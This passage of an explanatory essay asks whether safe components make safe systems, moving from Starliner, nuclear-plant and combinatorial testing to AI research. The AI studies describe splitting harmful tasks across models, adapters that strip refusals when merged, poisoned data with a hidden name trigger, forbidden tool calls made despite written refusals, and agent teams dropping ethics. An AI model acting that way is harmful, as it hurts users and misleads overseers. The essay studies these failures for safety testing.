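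Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that John Mulholland, who managed the programme for Boeing, said his engineers had split the mission into segments because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Their joint simulation with the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, stopped when the capsule separated. The missed firing was due about half an hour after lift-off, and Mulholland said that running the simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error. The wrong clock caused no visible problem during the launch segment, and testers presumably began the later segments with a correct one.

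The mishap prompted Boeing and NASA to search the rest of the software while the capsule was still in orbit, and they found a second error. Before re-entry, Starliner drops its service module, which then fires its thrusters to move away. The module's propulsion controller needs one map of the thrusters for before separation and another for after, and Boeing had loaded only the first. Without the second, the module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing had tested this part of the software with a simulated controller because the real one was in New Mexico for test firings, and the simulated one also had the wrong map. Once the real controller was back in the laboratory, engineers reproduced the problem and sent up a correction in time.

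A joint NASA and Boeing review team listed 61 corrective actions for the two software errors. GeekWire reported that the team also found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing. The final list had 80 recommendations, including an end-to-end test before every flight with as much flight hardware as possible. Boeing and NASA ran the first such test in April 2021. *Boeing's Starliner Completes Full Space Station Mission Simulation* (2021), a NASA account republished by SciTechDaily, describes a five-day simulation that ran from 26 hours before the simulated launch through docking and landing, with flight controllers using their real procedures. The simulation took several months to prepare.

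The teams ran the same kind of rehearsal before Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in June 2024. On the approach to the station, five thrusters failed, and for a time the crew could not move the spacecraft forward. NASA's investigation identified the probable causes as propellant vaporising on its way to the thrusters, deformed Teflon parts in the valves, and the firing demands of the guidance system, according to SpaceQ (2026). Testing before the 2019 flight had already shown engineers that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified range, as The Space Review's *We failed them* recounts.

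An end-to-end run can only reveal failures in the parts it includes. The rehearsals took place mostly in a software laboratory, where no thruster heated up. A full-length software run was a good remedy for the clock error, but the thrusters needed a test under realistic heat and firing patterns. In 2025 NASA and Boeing planned to fire several thrusters together inside a single housing, according to a NASA release quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA/Boeing* (2025). Such a test can include the heat that each thruster receives from its neighbours, which a test of one thruster alone would miss.

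### Gaps between the test steps

A single test of the whole system is sometimes impractical. To test an emergency circuit at a nuclear plant from end to end, operators may have to cut power to important equipment and start large pumps and diesel generators. They therefore test many circuits in pieces, but the separate tests may leave part of a circuit untested.

The NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), the regulator's letter to every American nuclear operator, describes a gap in testing at Fermi 2 in Michigan. In July 1994 the plant's staff reviewed their procedures for the circuit that starts the residual heat removal pumps, which cool the reactor after it shuts down. One procedure tested the electrical part of the circuit and another tested the control logic, but neither tested the wires connecting the two. Over the following months, the staff found similar omissions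 in many other safety systems.

Engineers close such gaps by overlapping the tests, so that each one covers part of what the previous one covered. The electrician from the smoke alarm example might blow smoke into the detector and measure the voltage at the detector's terminals, then connect a power supply to the siren's terminals and listen. Both tests would pass even if the wire between the detector and the siren were broken. If she instead measures the voltage at the siren's end of the wire in the first test, and connects the supply at the detector's end in the second, both tests include the wire and would detect the break.

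Overlapping tests of a circuit can still miss a failure if the circuit has several signal paths. At Fermi 2, several paths could start an emergency diesel generator, and the procedures did not test them separately. If one path works, the generator starts and the test passes, even if another path has been broken for years. To check each path, testers have to block all the others.

The letter is better evidence that gaps in testing were common than that they hid many faults. Most of the circuits worked when operators finally tested them in full, and the NRC knew of no case in which a gap had left a safety system unavailable in a real event. It was still concerned because a defect in an untested section could go unnoticed for a long time. It had sent six notices about the problem since 1988, but gaps remained. The NRC now asked operators to compare their circuit drawings with their test procedures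 and make sure that every section was covered by some test. It also reminded them to test any modified circuit in full instead of waiting for the next routine test.

The same approach would have helped with Starliner, but only if Boeing's engineers had started each test segment from the state the previous one left behind, including the clock. If they had reset the clock at the start of each segment, the tests could have overlapped by an hour and still missed the error.

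### Combinations nobody thought of

Other failures occur only under an unusual combination of settings, and nobody can try every combination. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. Testing all 10²⁰ combinations would take about three million years at a million tests a second.

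The three researchers therefore counted how many conditions have to coincide to trigger a real failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They counted conditions of any kind, including several inputs to a single component, so their "fault interactions" cover more than failures between components. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, only three involved more than two conditions, and none involved more than four. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.

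If few conditions matter, testers can cover every small combination without covering every large one. Suppose a smoke alarm can run on mains or battery power, have one siren or two, and use a smoke detector or a heat detector. There are eight possible set-ups. Testing all pairs of settings takes only four:

| Test | Power | Sirens | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mains | One | Smoke |
| 2 | Mains | Two | Heat |
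| 3 | Battery | One | Heat |
| 4 | Battery | Two | Smoke |

The four tests cover every pair of settings from different columns. If the battery is too weak to drive two sirens, test 4 reveals the fault. But if the alarm fails only with a battery, two sirens and a heat detector together, it passes all four tests, and only testing all eight set-ups would be sure to reveal the fault.

The savings grow quickly with the number of inputs, because each test covers many combinations at once. Kuhn and colleagues' device has 190 pairs of inputs, and each pair can take 100 combinations of values, for a total of 19,000. A single test covers 190 of these, so 100 tests would be enough if no test repeated a combination. One program for designing such tests covered them all in 180. Covering every combination of values for every set of four inputs would take at least 10,000 tests and in practice perhaps 20,000,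 while doing the same for sets of six would take at least a million.

Pairwise testing seems to do worse where components meet. Kuhn and colleagues review tests of planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, in which covering all pairs found more than 80 per cent of two kinds of planning error but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

Later data support the general pattern. *Our Research Program*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, describes thousands of failure reports in which all or nearly all failures involved six variables or fewer. But these reports include only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and a fault that needs eight conditions would rarely cause a failure. Comparison with exhaustive testing avoids this bias. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cites several studies in which covering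 combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Such comparisons are possible only for programs with few enough inputs to test exhaustively, and NIST does not guarantee that the method will find all defects.

Kuhn and colleagues say the method amounts to exhaustive testing only if no failure requires more conditions at once than the tests combine, each input has a small set of distinct values, and the system's behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. When an input can take any value in a range, testers divide the range into classes and assume that the system behaves the same way for every value in a class.

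Tests can miss a failure when their list of values is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the Ariane 501 failure to a single condition, a higher horizontal velocity than on earlier rockets, so in principle even the simplest tests could have found it. But if testers had taken their velocities from Ariane 4, no test would have included the value that caused the failure, however many factors it combined. Starliner's clock error depended on the sequence of events, specifically when the capsule read the time.

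Ordinary language is harder still to test, because nobody can list all the messages people might type to an AI model. Testers can list features of a message, such as its language, its length and whether the model has tools, and test every pair of their values. Two messages with identical features can still get very different responses, so passing every pair is useful evidence but does not rule out a failure on the next message.

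### Designing parts so that separate tests count

Engineers can also limit how parts affect each other, so that they learn more about how a part will behave in the system by testing it alone. Bloomfield and Rushby describe designers who constrain a system to match the model they use to analyse it, for example by making every component act at fixed times. The designers then have far fewer possible sequences of events to analyse.

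Several programs often share one computer in an aircraft, and engineers commonly use partitioning to keep them from interfering with each other. The operating system gives each program its own area of memory and its own slots of processor time. A faulty program can't overwrite another's data or use up its time, so engineers can test each program separately and expect it to behave the same way when the others are running. They can also replace one program without retesting all the rest. But they have to test the partitioning itself very thoroughly, because a fault there could affect every program.

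Partitioning blocks only the routes that designers did not intend. Ariane 5's main computer received the fatal diagnostic output over the connection built for flight data, so partitioning would not have stopped it.

For the intended routes between parts, engineers write interface contracts, which specify the units, range of values, and timing of what one part may send to another, and how the receiver can tell a fault report from ordinary data. The assume-guarantee proofs described earlier use the same kind of statement in mathematical form. A contract for Starliner's clock would have stated that the rocket's time was valid only after the final countdown had begun.

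Software can check some contracts while the system is running, but this may be too late. If Ariane 5's main computer had recognised and rejected the diagnostic output, the rocket would still have had no working source of guidance. A check years earlier would have been more useful. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, and concluded that this would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

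The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, has a formal procedure for parts developed before their makers know which car will use them. The standard's term for such a part is a "safety element out of context". For example, a chip maker may develop a processor for braking systems before any car maker has chosen it. The chip maker writes down assumptions about the future car, including the safety requirements the chip will have to meet and what the surrounding parts will do, and then develops and tests the chip against those assumptions.

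The car maker, as integrator, must check each assumption against the actual car. Suppose the chip's maker has assumed that when the chip signals an internal fault, another part will cut the power to the brake motor within 10 milliseconds. If that part takes 50 milliseconds, the chip could pass every test and still be unsafe in this car. The car maker can speed up the other part, have the chip changed, or show that 50 milliseconds is fast enough here, but it must not rely on the chip's test results and ignore the mismatch.

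Ariane 5's inertial unit was in effect an element used out of context, since its software relied on assumptions about Ariane 4's flight. Nobody checked those assumptions against the new trajectory, partly because the reasoning behind them was hard to find in a large volume of documents. The ISO 26262 procedure assigns someone to make that check, but, like an assume-guarantee proof, it covers only written assumptions.

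### Can a part be safe by itself?

Leveson, the MIT engineer who warned about interaction failures, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts. An engineer can say how often a valve sticks, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing what flows through it, what happens when it sticks, and who or what is nearby. A reliable valve that opens on command is still dangerous if the command comes at the wrong moment, while an unreliable one may be harmless if nothing important depends on it.

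She therefore begins with the losses that the system must prevent and works down. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts ask how each command in the system could cause harm if it is not given when needed, is given when it should not be, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or stops too soon. For Starliner, they would ask what could prevent or mistime the orbit firing, which would quickly lead them to the clock. Analysts can do this before there is anything to test, but it depends on their asking the right questions about each command.

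Aviation regulation partly reflects the same view. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the agency considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Developers must still follow good practice in writing and testing the code, whatever the software is for.

The best argument for component evidence also comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the design and its implementation met the safety requirements, even though engineers do this mostly with code reviews, automated code analysis and ordinary testing. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed or underestimated a hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system pushed the nose down in response to a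 faulty reading from a single sensor, a possibility the designers had not dealt with properly.

Leveson can fairly cite these accidents as support, since more testing against the same requirements would not have prevented them. But the record also suggests that checking a system and its parts against good requirements works very well and has removed a whole class of failures from a demanding industry.

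Component tests can also reach conditions that a test of the whole system can't. Engineers subjected Ariane's inertial unit to harsher environments than any flight would, and they used a simulated unit partly because they could make it fail on purpose. The first full test of a rocket under real acceleration is a flight, and in 1996 the rocket was destroyed in that test. Component test results apply to the whole system when the property tested does not depend on the surroundings, like the strength of a bolt at a given temperature, or when someone has written down how it depends on them and checked that the system meets those conditions.

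When engineers have only weak evidence about a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding another to compensate, such as a "guard" that checks the first one's behaviour while the system runs. A guard can be much simpler than what it protects. For instance, a nuclear plant's protection system can monitor whether pressure, temperature and a few other quantities stay within set limits, without detailed sensing of the core. Engineers can then concentrate on gathering their strongest evidence about the guard, as long as staying within the limits keeps the plant safe.

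General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly because their makers intend them as components for a wide range of applications. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think the developers of each application have to analyse the hazards, and they suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to those developers. In the terms of ISO 26262, such a model is an element out of context, and its maker should list the assumptions on which its test results depend. Nobody yet knows how to write that list with much confidence for a model that learned its behaviour from data.

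## Do safe AI components make a safe AI system?

Developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every product that will contain them, so they mostly test the model by itself, for example by checking that it refuses harmful requests. Researchers have combined models that do well on such tests with other models, add-on modules, extra training data, tools and other agents. Many of the combinations were less safe than their parts, although some of these failures took much more effort to produce than others.

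### One refused task, two models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how a person can combine models to get harmful help that no single model will provide. The most capable models refuse harmful requests, while weaker models that anyone can download comply more often but lack the skill. But many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless by itself with an easy part that is harmful. The person can give the difficult part to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one.

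In one experiment, researchers tried to get AI models to write harmful programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw, using 300 pairings of a programming task with a flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model they used, never succeeded. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model from Meta, succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases when it did the whole task at once and 3.3 per cent when it did the task in two parts. Together, the two models succeeded in 42.7 per cent. Splitting the task barely helped when Llama did both parts, so the improvement came mainly from combining the models.

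A test of either model alone shows little wrong. Claude refused harmful requests, as its developer intended, and the requests that reached it in the combination were ordinary programming requests, which it should accept. Llama failed at nearly everything, so a tester would have called it harmless. The harm requires both Claude's skill and Llama's willingness, so it is a conjunctive dependency of the kind in Spera's theorem. Anthropic could not have prevented it by making Claude refuse harmful requests more reliably, unless Claude also refused ordinary programming requests.

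The developer of the capable model also cannot control what people combine it with. A year later, another company may release a more willing or more skilled model that changes what people can do with the first one. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep attacking combinations of models for as long as a model is in use.

The gain from combining models varied a lot. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24.3 per cent of cases alone and 49.7 per cent with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25.3 per cent alone, but only 24.3 per cent with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the test. Testing either of these two weak models alone would already have raised concern. The experiment is also limited because Claude wrote the programming tasks, another AI model judged the results, and all the models are now several generations old. The percentages are out of date, but the method still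 works wherever one model is more capable and another refuses fewer harmful requests.

### Add-on modules that are safe until someone merges them

People often customise a downloadable model with an adapter, a small file of changes to the model's parameters that gives it a new skill. Public repositories host thousands of adapters and usually check them one at a time, if they check them at all. A user who wants two skills can merge two adapters, which adds both sets of changes to the model.

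Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained pairs of adapters to be safe separately and unsafe together (LoRA is the standard type of adapter). In the main pair, one adapter taught a writing style and the other taught mathematics, and each improved the model at its subject. With either adapter alone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of a standard set of harmful requests. With both, it complied with 91 or 100 per cent of them, depending on which of two automatic judges marked the answers. The results for a Llama and a Gemma model were similar. On a harder set of requests that Ding had not used in training, Qwen complied with 10.5 and 4.0 per cent with the single adapters and 68.6 per cent with both, as marked by the stricter judge. The merged model did as well as the original on a test of general knowledge, so that kind of quality check would not have revealed the problem.

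Leaks through separate containment penetrations add up, but the effects of these adapters don't combine that way. Merging adds each adapter's changes to the model's parameters, and the model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its parameters. Two adapters can therefore each leave the model's refusals intact when merged alone, but remove them when merged together.

Ding produced this effect deliberately, using a training procedure that alternated between each adapter alone and the pair to shape all three behaviours. When Ding merged each of the two adapters with an unrelated coding adapter, Llama 3 8B complied with 16.4 per cent of the harder requests in one case and 4.3 per cent in the other. It complied with 16.0 per cent with the coding adapter alone and 5.6 per cent with no adapter. The coding adapter was not designed to do harm, but it roughly tripled compliance by itself, which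 an ordinary component test would have found.

A repository can't test every combination of adapters in advance, since 10,000 adapters make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. A user who runs one combination needs to test only that one, but few users will. An attacker could also encourage the dangerous merger by publishing the two adapters as a set.

### Training data that does harm only when diluted

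A batch of training data is also a component. A developer might check a suspect batch by fine-tuning a model on it (continuing the model's training on a small set of examples) and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a batch can pass this check and still do harm once the developer mixes it with clean data.

Their simplest experiment used a harmless habit, answering only in German. They told the model Qwen3-8B to do this and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a copy of a model can pick up the original's habits even from data like this, but a copy fine-tuned on only these lists never answered in German. When the team added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without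 the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on only the original 5,000 lists produced no German, so the extra steps were not the cause.

This is probably because Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Fine-tuning tends to make the smallest change that fits the data, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the name, which is only one word in each example. The habit then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which involves no number lists. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, so the habit can only be linked to the name.

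The team put this into a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that shows up in conversation is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* ranges from 0 for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned ones to 1 for clean examples of the same form. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same form shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to 76 per cent. Adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3 per cent. The formula doesn't explain why one model learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

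The effect was smaller when the habit was harmful. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant cheats to satisfy a grader, each with an instruction to do so. After fine-tuning on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7 per cent of the time under the same instruction, up from 4.3 per cent before. When one example in five involved cheating and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent under that instruction but stayed at 4.5 per cent under a normal one. When the clean examples were mathematics problems, the rate under the cheating instruction was only 6.0 per cent, so the clean examples have to resemble the cheating ones to produce the larger increase.

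The language experiments used two small models and the researchers' own poisoned data, and nobody has yet shown the effect in the full training of a large model. If it occurs there, testing the finished model would help only if the test included the trigger. For example, a tester who never mentioned Michael would have found no German. Removing the features that reveal where each example came from, before mixing data from several sources, might work better. In the number experiment, removing the names from every example eliminated the effect in all nine settings the team tried, though they have not tested this as a defence.

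### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

The combinations described so far required an attacker or an unlucky mixture of data. But almost every AI agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. Much of the evidence that the model is safe comes from its behavior in chat.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five downloadable models the same 384 harmful requests twice, once as plain chat and once with tools, such as one that retrieves patient records or one that changes a student's grade. A fixed program checked whether the model's tool call broke a rule, for instance by leaving out a required approval. The table shows how often that happened, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

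| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat | Unsafe call on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |

Refusals in chat carried over to tool calls only partly, and the extent differed by model. The third column would contain only zeros if refusals carried over perfectly, and the last two columns would match if they didn't carry over at all. A refusal in chat roughly halved the chance of an unsafe call for Llama and Gemma, but hardly changed it for Qwen. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so a chat test would have rated them as equals.

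The experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of wording, because the requests in the second version named the tools to use. The researchers also scored only the single tool call that the model proposed, without running it. Compared with a neutral instruction, instructions that stressed safety cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen.

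More capable models have the same problem. For *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran 17,420 trials in February 2026 with six leading models of the time, looking for cases in which a model refused a request in its final message after it had already made a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times, but it had made the forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79 per cent). For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7 per cent. Even when the instructions stressed caution, such cases made up about 5 per cent of all trials that involved a harmful request.

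Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. A model might open a file, identify it as a patient's and withhold the contents. That still breaks the rule against opening the file, but it does less harm than a leak.

Claude also owed much of its good record to not using tools. With neutral instructions it avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other models, but in 74 per cent of trials it called no tool. When they did use tools, all the models stayed within the rules only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. A scaffold that pushed Claude to act more often might therefore make it look much worse. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocks forbidden calls. The models attempted these calls about as often as before, but private data appeared in their answers 6 to 31 percentage points less often, depending on the model.

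Safety training in text sometimes carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and no tool calls. Some of the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled harmless requests normally. Another, Llama 3.2 3B, also began to hold back on harmless requests. Before the fine-tuning, a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same message.

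The best evidence that chat scores are useful comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on harmful text requests worded to get around refusals and on harmful tasks they had to carry out as agents. After allowing for the models' general knowledge, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order, though the uncertainty is large (0.17 to 0.97). This fits with the other experiments, because a chat test can identify the safer of two models without showing how often either will do harm once it has tools.

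The rankings agreed only when the tests measured much the same thing. Across 18 models, the ranking on harmful tasks had almost no correlation (0.02) with a ranking of how well the models recognised that a harmless transcript was harmless. Llama 3.1 8B came first on the harmful tasks, last on the transcripts, and near the bottom at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. It may have come first partly because it couldn't finish the harmful tasks, since the score counts how much of each task an agent completes.

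### Groups of agents

When agents work with other agents, whether the whole system can be tested also depends on who controls it. Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government distinguishes three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can test and change the whole system. If several organisations put agents on a shared platform, each controls only its own agents and relies on common rules. On the open internet, no one has authority over the whole system. Nearly all the experiments with groups of agents belong to the first situation, which should be the easiest to manage.

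*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents built on the same model, both given the same jobs. In ten of the jobs, a simulated consultancy advised a client whose business goal conflicted with ethics. For example, a bank wanted more profit from its loans, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discrimination. In two software jobs, the agents built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, scored the advice with an AI grader based on the company's published principles for Claude, and scored the software by its results.

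With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but about 78 per cent of the gap in the consultancy jobs remained when the researchers left out the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' advice less ethical, giving it an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

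Transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent divided the job, and agents with a narrow task, such as a financial projection, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Jones and colleagues' attacker divided a task on purpose to get the same effect. Second, when some agents did raise concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The gap depended on the model. The table shows how far the teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

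| Job | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two settings and left it unchanged in the third. In the consultancy jobs, the scores of single agents built on the two models differed by 0.07, which could be due to chance, while the teams' scores differed by 0.50. A test of single agents would therefore have missed nearly all the improvement. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent. They chose scenarios in which ethics and profit conflict, and they claim only that a gap exists in some realistic cases.

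How a group of agents is arranged can also matter. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order the same agents acted in shifted the approval rate of their decisions by up to 59 percentage points for one small Llama model. In such a case, a test of one arrangement is weak evidence about another.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opposing positions. At every step they picked one agent at random, told it what all the others supported and asked it to choose. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the chance that an agent chose the first position almost always followed one formula:

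*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

Here *m* is the first position's lead in the group, from −1 if nobody supports it to 1 if everybody does. *β* is the agent's tendency to follow the majority, and *h* is the agent's own preference, which is positive if the agent favours the first position. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses its preferred position 69 per cent of the time, and the group soon settles on that position. But if more than about 72 per cent of the agents start on the other side, the majority's influence outweighs the preference, and a large group settles with about 94 per cent of its members on the side they all disfavour. With *β* at 2, a group can get stuck like this whenever *h* is below about 0.27.

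The researchers measured *β* and *h*, calculated which groups could get stuck, and then ran groups that began with 95 per cent of their agents on the disfavoured side. The calculation correctly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the pairs of positions could trap a group. The choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels could not trap a group, because the preference for renewables was too strong.

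De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee that the group will be safe, which is right if testers check only what an agent prefers. But *β* and *h* both describe how a single agent behaves, so a component test that also measured how the agent responds to a majority would have predicted the groups' failures. This is one of the few cases in which component results and a rule for combining them gave the right answer for a whole AI system. The system was unusually simple, with identical agents that only chose between two options.

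The studies also give little reason to call their agents safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that they use different notions of alignment, and that none established that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned if it simply follows its own default opinion.

Some groups of AI agents have behaved well in tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports tests of whether training Avalon-M1-Mini on rewards for the group's results had made it dangerous in groups. No agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 per cent of the agents in the role of engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. These results are reassuring about those scenarios, but the model's developers chose the scenarios and ran the tests themselves.

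### Failures in deployed systems

Laboratory experiments can't show what goes wrong in ordinary use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 reports of failures in working AI systems, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies.

In one case, a company used a model to answer questions from a collection of documents. Its search software turns each document and each question into a list of numbers, then returns the documents whose numbers best match the question's. A scheduled update switched the documents to a new numbering method but left the questions on the old one. The search still returned documents, most of them irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers based on them for nine days until a user complained. Each part was working, so the health checks on the parts found nothing. About half of the 150 incidents involved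 silent failures like this. They took an average of 4.2 days to notice, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

The share of incidents that arose at boundaries between components depends on the definition. Paul and Nandy put 24 of their 150 incidents, or 16 per cent, in a category for mismatches between components, such as incompatible data formats. But they sorted all 150 by the boundary where the failure began, so by that definition the share is 100 per cent. An intermediate count would add to the 24 the failure types that most clearly involve two parts that don't fit: search indexes out of step with the queries (16 incidents), models that invent answers from poor search results (12) and outside tools whose data format has changed (8). The total would then be 60 incidents, or 40 per cent, although some of them may have had a simpler cause.

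Paul and Nandy included only incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components, where the cause was documented and users noticed the effect or it alerted the staff on call. Their data therefore can't show whether combined systems fail more often than single models, and they exclude failures that nobody noticed. Most of the incidents concern quality, not safety. The named types that involve security, such as bypassed safeguards, add up to 12 per cent.

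At least one of the accounts also seems incomplete. It traces the loss of 23 per cent of a system's results to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when one program passed it to another. Standard 64-bit arithmetic stores both as the same number, so something else must have gone wrong.

The remedies resemble the interface contracts of conventional engineering. Paul and Nandy deliberately introduced faults into a test system with six components. Strict rules about the form of data at every boundary prevented 92 per cent of the integration failures, and checks on the quality of what one component passed to the next caught 73 per cent of the silent ones. The faults were of types they had already listed, so the figures would probably be lower for unexpected faults.

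The components often belong to different companies. One may train the model, another adapt it, a third supply a filter and a fourth sell the product. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way interactions along such a supply chain can compound. They argue that evaluators mostly assess components independently and give too little thought to how the components reinforce or counteract one another. They sensibly want audits of whole systems to complement tests of models. Their paper argues for studying cascades but does not measure how common they are.

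Whole-system tests don't make component tests redundant either. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find two figures in a video and invented them instead. Human reviewers had found four faults in the run. Checks of the individual steps caught the invention and a badly formed tool call. An assessment of the whole run caught the invention, the poor searching and the agent's habit of repeating failed attempts, but missed the tool call. The researchers work for a company that sells such evaluations, and they chose this single example to make the point.

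### How common are these failures?

Ding trained adapters to fail when combined, Clarke and colleagues designed their poisoned data, and Jones and colleagues' attacker deliberately tried to get around the refusals. These cases show that safe components can make an unsafe system, but they don't show how often ordinary combinations are unsafe.

The experiments with tools come closer to ordinary use, because the researchers took existing models and changed only the setting. But they still chose harmful requests, and in some trials pressed the model to act. Estimating how often safe components combine into an unsafe system would need results from component tests and whole-system tests on a broad sample of real products, like the records plant operators have kept for containments.

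Researchers seldom collect even the two kinds of result that such a comparison requires. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, reviewed 348 studies that replaced one decision-making component of an agent, such as the part that chooses tools or decides when to stop. They looked closely at 94 results, 92 from 40 of these studies and two from elsewhere. Only 33 of the 94 compared how well the agent did its tasks before and after the change, and only 14 of those 33 gave the uncertainty of that comparison. Zhang and Chang picked the results for their relevance, so the counts are not an estimate for the whole field.

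One study in their review shows why a component's own score can mislead. The researchers added a monitor that warned an agent when a task seemed to be going wrong, together with information on how to recover, and the agent finished more tasks. But it did about as well when they issued the same number of warnings at other moments. The difference was 0.9 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 5. The improvement came from the recovery information, so a monitor with a better detection score might have made no difference to the agent's work.

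## Can a dangerous AI ability be judged from tests of its steps?

Developers and governments also test AI agents for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network or setting up a copy of the agent on rented computers. These tasks are long, and success can be rare. An agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail all of a hundred test runs, just like an agent that can never succeed. Testers have therefore tried to judge whether an agent can do the whole task by testing it on the steps. They can measure how often the agent succeeds at each step and combine the results, or look for a necessary step that the agent can't do.

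### Multiplying the steps

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method for estimating an agent's chance of completing a long task. They divide the task into milestones, which the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, they run the agent several times from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. They then multiply the success rates to get the estimate.

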